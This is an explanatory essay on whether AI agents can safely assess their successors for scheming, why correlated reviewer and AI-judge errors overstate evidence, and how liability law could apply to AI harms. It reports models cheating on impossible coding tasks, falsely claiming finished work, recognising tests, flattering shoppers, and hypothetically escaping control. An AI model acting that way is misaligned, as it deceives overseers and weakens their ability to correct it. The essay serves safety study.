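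Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of agents helps people to study the next. This work produces an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If the estimate is good enough, the company releases that model, which then helps to assess its successor. The researchers assume that the first agents aren't scheming, to find out what could go wrong even then.

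The argument distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. On a crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, experts can verify success and agree on it. People can judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how they know. The danger comes from fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

A safety assessment includes at least two tasks like this. One is judging how well results from substitute tests apply to the real model. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, because they can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. The other task is combining many uncertain results into one estimate.

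Agents trained on human approval will make mistakes on these tasks that people don't notice. Suppose a set of AI-written papers contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 74 errors and miss 26. The developer then trains the agents on the reviewers' verdicts until the obvious errors disappear. If the next set of papers still contains 20 subtle errors, reviewers find 2 and miss 18. The number they find has fallen by 97%, but the number they miss by only 31%.

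Reviewers may miss some errors because no human researcher would make them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which the model being tested could see and realize it is in a test. A reviewer can easily check file names once she knows to look, but models can pick up much subtler clues that she may not know about. Agents can also produce far more research than people have time to read properly, and people may eventually be unable to understand some of their arguments.

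There is already some evidence that models misrepresent their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests of two models from the first half of 2026 on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can usually catch this kind of error at present, so the tests show that models will give reviewers false results but don't show whether reviewers will believe them.

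Human researchers make undetected errors too. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Physicists could recover from this error because believing in the aether for a few decades did little harm. A company that wrongly believes its AI model is safe, however, may release it before anyone finds the error.

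### Ten reviews with the same blind spot

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Suppose ten reviewers examine a dangerous model, and each has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If they miss it independently, the chance that all ten do so is

*0.2^10*,

or about one in ten million. But if they would all miss it for the same reason, such as a shared belief that models can't recognise a test, the chance is one in five. The other nine reviews then add nothing to the first.

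The reviewers needn't share all their mistakes for this to matter. Suppose each of the ten still misses the danger 20% of the time overall, but 5% of the time a shared blind spot makes them all miss it. If their other mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss the danger is about 5%, nearly half a million times what it would be if all their mistakes were independent.

Suppose the company thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance the model was dangerous. Suppose also that its ten reviewers never raise false alarms, and all of them clear the model. Even with an accurate error rate for every reviewer, the company will put the remaining chance of danger at about one in 90 million if it treats their mistakes as independent. If all their mistakes have the same cause, the true figure is about one in 46.

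Bowkis and colleagues make the same point with ten research papers that all rely on one theory of what drives an agent's behaviour. Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique, but others aren't. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once. The company could instead base its assessment on a few key papers, which would be easier to combine. But if an agent chooses those papers, the company has to trust the agent's judgement about which ones matter.

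This is an argument about what could happen, and the paper doesn't estimate how likely it is. The argument is also weaker if a company can withdraw a release. Giving the model to a few closely monitored users first would lower the stakes of a mistaken assessment, but that helps only if the model behaves the same way with them as it would with millions.

### Judging the work or judging its source

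When people can't check a piece of work directly, they often rely on what they know about who produced it. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives the example of a textbook on string theory, a difficult branch of physics. A reader could try to follow its claims, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation. Or she could look into the reputations of the professors who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it, which he calls process-focused evaluation. The PCAOB's plan to inspect audit firms' quality-control systems is similar to process-focused evaluation.

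In practice, people rely both on reviewing the work and on having some reason to trust whoever did it. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes Bob's alibi because the story is detailed and consistent. The story is good evidence only if Bob couldn't have made it up, so it would prove very little if Bob were far cleverer than the detective. Likewise, a manager's review of an employee's code may be good enough to catch honest mistakes but not bugs hidden on purpose, so she also needs some reason to trust him.

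AI systems can help people judge the output. They might break a long argument into smaller steps, or two of them might debate whether it is right while a person acts as judge. Researchers call these methods scalable oversight. Carlsmith doubts that they will always be enough, because a large team of people with no training in physics probably couldn't judge new work in string theory, even if each of them checked only a small piece. Bowkis and colleagues add that some of the smaller steps will still need difficult judgements, and that existing methods don't specify how to combine uncertain answers that may be wrong for the same reason.

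Researchers can judge the model itself by studying how it behaves as its work gets harder to check. Suppose they can grade physics problems at levels one and two but not at level three. They train a model on level one and test it on level two. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level three. But this could fail if the model can identify which work people can grade and behaves well only on that work. Carlsmith therefore thinks it is especially important to detect scheming, partly by examining a model's internal workings.

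His optimism depends on the kind of research. Work is easiest to judge when it improves a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Ordinary science is harder to judge, but scientists can test a claim with new experiments or check the mathematics. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think about an argument and debate it, and they have to rely on the work without first seeing the answer. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith wouldn't call it conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions.

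People have a good record of judging science but a much weaker one of judging philosophy, where disagreements last for centuries. Much alignment research consists of experiments on AI models, and researchers can run these experiments quickly and in many variations. Carlsmith thinks AI systems could therefore do much of this work reliably, then use it to improve methods for judging conceptual research. For example, researchers could hide mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them.

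Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than their titles suggest. He expects that people could do most of the conceptual work needed to safely build the first AI systems that are about as good as the best human researchers. But he accepts that somebody would still have to combine the experimental results into a judgement about risk, and Bowkis and colleagues expect some of the most dangerous errors at that step. They disagree largely about whether people can do it well enough, and more experiments wouldn't settle that, even if they were sound.

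### Training on simulated outcomes

Companies often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to give answers that people rate highly. People usually give these ratings before they know how the chatbot's advice worked out, so a chatbot can get a good rating by making a bad product sound good. If real outcomes come too late, a developer could simulate them.

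*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a method of rating a chatbot's advice after a simulated outcome. The chatbots advised shoppers who wanted, say, a television with a particular resolution. A chatbot could see the features of three products, but the shopper couldn't. During training, a larger AI model played the shopper. It chose a product or bought nothing, learned whether the purchase met the requirement, and then rated the chatbot's service. The researchers trained other chatbots on ratings given before the outcome.

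They scored each decision by its utility to the shopper. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when $1,200 would have been enough scored 0.8.

The team then recruited 200 people to play the shopper. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome.

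| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought, so immediate ratings would not have shown a difference between them. On average, people who used the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing.

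Knowing the outcome often misleads people who review doctors, but it helped here because the shoppers couldn't see the products' features for themselves and the training used thousands of purchases.

The simulator didn't have to be very good. In a separate test without human participants, training on immediate ratings produced an average utility of −0.71. Training with a simulator raised this to 0.18 when the simulator was a large model, and to 0.12 when it was the chatbot's own, much smaller model. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes do limited harm as long as the chatbot's advice can't influence those mistakes, because the chatbot then gains nothing by making a product sound better than it is.

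But this simulator's task was easy because the researchers had listed every product's features and it mostly had to compare a purchase with that list. To judge the flood barrier, a simulator would have to predict how the ground will move over thirty years. If it underestimates the sinking as the designer did, it will approve the faulty barrier and train the system to design more of them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long processes with many stages. They also used small models from 2023 and 2024 and shoppers who weren't spending their own money, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

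### Waiting for a better reviewer

A developer could instead keep records of today's work and ask a stronger model to review them in a few years. If that model understands sinking ground better than the flood barriers' designer did, it could find the fault before any barrier fails. If it finds the fault after five years, about 500 barriers will have it instead of 3,000, and the cities will have 25 years to reinforce the oldest.

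Later review would help much less with the safety assessment. If the dangerous model escaped in the first week, a correct review five years later could only explain what happened. The reviewer might also have the same fault. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each model helps to assess the next, so a mistake in today's assessment could affect which models are available to review it.

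Models can share mistakes even if neither helped to build the other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with an answer key. They used five small models with two sets of instructions each, making ten judges in all. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated. For *n* judges with an average correlation of *r*, the number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence is

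*n / (1 + (n − 1)r)*.

For these ten judges, the answer is about 3.5. This figure measures how precisely the group's votes estimate an average. It doesn't mean three or four judges would reach the same verdicts as all ten.

Stronger judges made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their mistakes overlapped. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their mistakes had an average correlation of 0.56, so by the same formula the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. If two such judges are each wrong 8% of the time, the second will repeat about 60% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 8% if their mistakes were independent.

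Errors in the answer key might explain part of this, since accurate judges would all disagree with the key where it is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding errors to the key hardly changed the correlation among the ten weaker judges. But such errors could matter more for judges that disagree with the key only 8% of the time.

The same study also gives some support for waiting. The errors of a strong judge and a weak one had a correlation of only 0.07. Given the judges' average error rates, this implies that a strong judge would repeat about one in seven of a weak judge's mistakes. A model much better than today's might therefore catch most of what today's models miss, while a slightly better one might not. This evidence is indirect, because the strong and weak judges were different models available at the same time, and they were comparing short answers instead of reviewing years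 of research.

Paying for a better model doesn't always help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge at grading work against written criteria. Their errors were correlated, even when the researchers used each company's higher tier of model. The language models also made nearly all of one rival judge's confident errors, even with more effort spent on each decision. The researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading of the criteria, or disagreement among the human graders who had set the standard.

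A later model may also find a fault that people can't confirm. If it rejects the theory behind the particle accelerator with an argument that no physicist can follow, people have two incomprehensible arguments and must decide which model to trust. They would need evidence about the later model, such as how often it catches known mistakes and how often it finds fault with good work.

Researchers can start collecting that evidence now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI assistance. They also suggest testing models on finished research that is too recent to have been in the models' training data. A model that finds 95 of 100 hidden errors would be a useful reviewer, but this result would measure only how well it finds the kinds of error the first team thought to hide. A real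 safety assessment may fail because of a kind of error that nobody thought to include in the test.

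## Assigning liability for AI work

If a reviewer finds that an AI system planned a city's flood barrier badly, punishing the system would achieve nothing, because it has no savings, licence or career to lose. A penalty can improve the system's work only if it falls on people who can retrain it, restrict what it does or stop using it.

### Who can change the system

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that reads chest scans, and the system misses a tumour that a competent radiologist would have seen. The radiologist on duty glances at the scan and accepts the result. She could have read the scan more carefully. The hospital chose the system and decided how much time she had to check its results. The developer chose how to train and test the system, and only the developer can correct the fault for every hospital that uses the system.

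This means a penalty on the developer affects many more cases than a penalty on one doctor. Suppose the system misses 200 such tumours a year across all its customers, and each costs the patient $500,000. Even if only 1.1% of negligent injuries led to a payment, as in New York, the developer would pay about two claims a year, compared with one every 90 years for a surgeon who skimped on preparation.

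But the developer's incentive could still be too weak. Suppose the developer could halve the number of missed tumours by spending $20 million a year on better training and testing. This would prevent $50 million of harm but, at the New York rate, save the developer only about $550,000 in liability payments. The spending would pay for itself only if at least 40% of missed tumours led to a payment.

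A developer might also protect itself instead of patients, by warning hospitals that a doctor must check every result and leaving the system as it was. *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* explains that such a warning might work because, under some American legal doctrines, a skilled professional who stands between a manufacturer and the user can break the chain of causation back to the manufacturer. These doctrines assume that the professional actually checks. If a hospital gives its radiologist one minute per scan because the AI is fast, she may be liable for work she had no time to judge.

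If the developer always paid for the harm, users would have less reason to prevent it. A firm that loses its database after giving an agent a vague instruction, for example, could have written a clearer one or kept a backup. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) shows that both sides have a reason to take care if the injurer must pay unless the victim was careless. The court then has to judge the victim's care, which is often easier than judging how the developer built the AI system.

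### Dropping the question of carelessness

Under strict liability, a court doesn't have to decide how careful the developer should have been or whether the developer met that standard. The patient with the missed tumour would still have to prove that the system's mistake harmed her, and the developer would still need enough money to pay.

The table compares these two kinds of liability with safety regulation, which a company must follow whether or not it has hurt anyone.

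| | Negligence | Strict liability | Safety regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard of care | Needed | Not needed | Needed in advance |
| A judgment that the company fell below it | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Proof of harm | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Proof of cause | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| A company able to pay for the harm | Needed | Needed | Not needed |

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks negligence claims against AI developers will often fail because, as he argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, negligence is hard to prove. A victim usually has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. If nobody knows how to make a powerful model safe, the only reliable precaution may have been not to build it, and courts are unlikely to require that.

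Strict liability also affects how much a company uses a risky system. Suppose a carefully built coding agent still causes $2 of harm per task on average, while each task brings its user and developer a combined benefit of $1. Under negligence, the developer pays nothing for this harm, so it has no financial reason to stop, even though the tasks do more harm than good. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the harm and raise its price by $2 per task to cover it, so customers would stop using the agent for those tasks.

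Shavell makes the same point about research and development, which courts find hard to include in a standard of care. A judge can ask whether a company ran a particular test, but can hardly say how much it should have spent looking for a better one. Strict liability gives the company a reason to work that out itself.

However, mistakes about what caused a harm matter more when a court doesn't ask whether the developer was careless. If a developer had to pay whenever a sick person got worse after asking its chatbot about their medicines, it would pay for much illness the chatbot didn't cause, and might withdraw a chatbot that helps most users. Under a negligence rule, the developer could avoid those payments by being careful, provided courts could recognise care.

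### Harm too large to pay for

Any system of liability works badly when the company can't pay. Steven Shavell studied this problem in two papers from 1983. One of them, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compares liability with regulation by who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and what each approach costs to run.

His mathematical model covers the first three. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), a company chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, so as to minimise

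*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*.

Here *p(x)* is the chance of an accident, *q* is the chance that a victim sues and wins, *h* is the harm, and *y* is the value of the company's assets. The last term means the company pays for the harm only up to *y*.

Suppose an AI company worth $20 billion plans to release a model that has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. Another round of safety testing would cost $100 million and halve that chance. The company ought to do the testing, because it would prevent $500 million of expected harm. But the company can lose no more than $20 billion, so testing reduces its own expected loss by only $10 million, or $5 million if victims had only a 50% chance of winning a suit. The incentive would be the same if the possible harm were $10 trillion, because the company's loss would still be capped at $20 billion. Weil makes this point in Noema, using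 the example of an AI system that kills a million people.

A regulator could require a company to test its model before release, whatever the company's assets. But in Shavell's model of regulation, the regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company's work is, so it sets the same standard for everyone. A company whose AI only sorts photographs may then test too much, while one whose AI can break into computers may test too little.

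Shavell finds that using both regulation and liability is usually best. The regulator can set a moderate standard, and the threat of liability pushes riskier companies to do more. But if victims are very unlikely to sue, or the company could pay for only a tiny share of the harm, liability adds nothing. In the example, liability gives the company an incentive worth only a tenth of the cost of the test, so the regulator would have to require it.

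The model assumes that the regulator knows which precautions reduce risk. Requiring a safety assessment would do little good if nobody could tell whether the assessment was right.

### Making companies pay for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes another way to deal with harms too large to pay for. When a company causes a smaller accident that reveals a danger of catastrophe, a court would make it pay punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish or deter. This would "pull forward" the liability for the catastrophe.

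Suppose the model above also has a 10% chance of causing a near miss, such as escaping its developer's control for a day and doing $10 million of damage. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion (one in 1,000 times $1 trillion). If courts would award $10 billion in punitive damages after a near miss, the developer's expected cost before releasing the model would also be $1 billion. Suppose the $100 million round of testing would halve the chances of both a near miss and a catastrophe. Testing would then save the developer about $500 million in expected damages, which is more than the testing costs, so it would test.

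The amount depends on probabilities that nobody knows well. If one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at one in 1,000 and another at one in 100,000, the right award is $10 billion by the first estimate and $100 million by the second. To assess OpenAI's liability for its agents' break-in at Hugging Face this way, a court would need to estimate how often similar failures could end in catastrophe. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil suggests that technical researchers lay the groundwork for such estimates.

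A company might also reduce near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose it spends $10 million on training its model to avoid small, visible accidents, and the chance of a near miss falls to 5%. Its expected bill drops by $500 million, but the risk of catastrophe stays the same. Weil accepted that this could happen in a reply to a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He wants awards to depend heavily on how much preventing that type of accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk. This is sensible, but courts would have to estimate another uncertain number.

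American law is a further obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court also said that punitive awards of much more than nine times the compensation would seldom be constitutional. The award in the example is a thousand times the compensation. A legislature could change the first rule but not the second, which comes from the Constitution.

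Even an award the courts allowed might be more than a small company could pay. Weil's framework therefore includes insurance requirements that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to an announcement of a talk he gave on it (Harvard College, 2026). An insurer that might owe $10 billion would have good reason to inspect the company's testing before release, much as the Alabama insurer gave anaesthetists a discount for using monitors. But the Alabama insurer knew that monitors worked, while an AI company's insurer would have to judge the same uncertain safety assessment as everyone else.

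Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that some catastrophes may come without a near miss, leaving no smaller accident to punish anyone for. He also notes that a company at the frontier can push its rivals to move faster and take less care, and that holding the company liable for the harm its rivals cause wouldn't be feasible or appropriate.

These limits are one reason some lawyers give liability a smaller role. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, discuss what liability can do before and after governments regulate. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, says they see it mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. He disagrees because he thinks liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that AI companies create risks for other people. His argument is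 convincing for harms a company can pay for, but for the largest harms it depends on near misses happening first and on courts setting roughly the right damages for them.

### Whether AI developers should answer as professionals

Courts could instead judge the people who build AI systems as they judge doctors. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, argues for paying more attention to the workers who design, test and maintain the systems. These workers' decisions may be easier to judge than the workings of a neural network. A court doesn't need to understand every calculation the model made to find out whether an engineer read a warning in a test report.

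In *AI Malpractice* (2024), the law professor Bryan Choi recommends strict liability for AI in the immediate future, rather than malpractice law, partly because AI is still new to ordinary life. As AI becomes established, he thinks courts should move to two kinds of negligence. They could require ordinary reasonable care where experts agree on a basic precaution, such as keeping a record of what an agent did, and apply the professional malpractice standard where experts disagree and developers have to use their discretion.

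Under Choi's plan, courts would not have to enforce a standard before one exists. The malpractice stage would have the same problems as medical malpractice law, since developers might all skip an expensive safety test or disagree about whether it was needed.

Sharma (2025) would go further and turn AI engineering into a profession. She thinks changing the standard of care won't improve AI development much without self-governing institutions and a change in engineers' culture. If engineers needed a licence, somebody who helped build an AI system would have a career to lose. But hundreds of people may work on one model, and an engineer can't make it safe if her managers insist on releasing it. She might take the blame for her employer's decisions, like a surgeon in a badly run hospital.

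### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has chosen a form of strict liability. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for the harm that defective products cause. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

An injured person has to show that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This definition leaves part of the problem of choosing a standard unresolved. If an AI system misses fewer tumours than most radiologists do, it isn't obvious whether a patient is entitled to expect it to find her tumour.

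The directive makes her claim easier to prove. If she presents enough facts to make it plausible, Article 9 lets the court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. If the developer doesn't comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the system was defective. If the complexity of the technology still makes her case excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, depending on which she has shown to be likely. The developer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

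That will help patients whose evidence is good but incomplete. It probably won't help the family in the earlier example of delayed cancer treatment. The chance that the delay caused the death was only 20%, and few judges would call that likely.

National law may also make AI records easier to use. A draft German law would let courts order a defendant to compile documents that don't yet exist, according to Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*. A patient's lawyer who couldn't read thousands of transcripts might then obtain an organised account of them. Somebody would still have to check that account, because the developer would have prepared it.

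A developer can escape liability under Article 11 by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence matters most for work that nobody can yet judge. If no expert could have found the fault in the flood barrier's design, the developer may owe nothing. The developer must also show that the defect remained undiscoverable while the product was under its control, and being able to send updates counts as control. So a developer that can still update its system has a reason to keep looking for faults. Countries can remove the defence for particular kinds of product if they justify doing so.

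The directive leaves out much of the harm that bad expert work causes. Only people, not companies, can claim under it. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) notes that the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses either, so neither a client who loses money because an AI system drafted a bad contract nor an investor misled by a poor AI audit can use it. People whose homes flood could claim for the damage, but Article 17 normally ends liability ten years after the product reached the market. If the barrier fails in its thirtieth year, that limit will have passed about twenty years earlier. The 25-year limit for personal injuries that take a long time to appear would not help them either.

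Countries had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In June, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that only Hungary had done so and that ten other countries had published drafts. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), though its government said it would meet the deadline. Delays matter because people generally can't sue a private company under a directive until their own country has put it into law.

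The EU had also planned a separate AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in ordinary liability law. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Claims outside the product rules therefore still depend largely on each country's law. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that strict product liability should cover software and AI, but it doesn't expect to publish its final report until late 2027.

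### Lawsuits in the United States

The United States has no equivalent national law on AI liability, so most claims rely on older state law. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 RAND report by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, analyses how that law might apply to AI developers when their models cause large-scale harm or other people use the models to cause it. The report emphasises that tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, varies considerably between states. A developer could therefore face different rules for the same mistake. Ramakrishnan later argued in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that tort law will be the main law governing frontier AI as long as advance regulation stays weak.

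American courts have not yet resolved whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida allowed claims about a chatbot's design and warnings to proceed in May 2025. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product for those claims, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The parties settled before the court decided whether the claims were right.

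Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service matters because strict product liability doesn't normally cover services. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, which calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in October, OpenAI also told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT isn't a product. That court is considering suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University.

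Causation is hard to prove in these cases because a person acted between the chatbot's answer and the harm. Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son's suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies this and attributes any harm at least partly to his misuse of the chatbot, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Even with a full record of the conversation, a court may not know what he would have done without it.

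The same newspaper reports a suit that is closer to medical malpractice. A woman died after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to take less of her epilepsy medicine, and her parents sued OpenAI. A court would judge a doctor who gave that advice by a familiar standard of care, but for a chatbot it would first have to decide which standard applies, if any.

Jurors can sometimes judge what employees did instead of judging the model. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, a woman alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions while he stalked her. According to the complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), an automated safety system closed his account for activity related to mass-casualty weapons, and an employee reviewed and restored it the next day. If that is true, jurors can decide whether the employee acted reasonably on the information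 he or she had, without needing to understand how ChatGPT works.

State governments have also begun to sue, which helps when injured people are unlikely to do so. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe despite designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). A Texas suit also alleges that wrong answers have humiliated professionals who relied on them (FOX 7 Austin, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). OpenAI says it has worked with experts to improve ChatGPT and add safeguards.

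Texas is seeking financial penalties and an injunction, a court order that can require a company to change what it does. An injunction could affect an AI system's behaviour more directly than damages could, and it would work even against a company that couldn't pay for the harm, but the judge would have to know which change to order.
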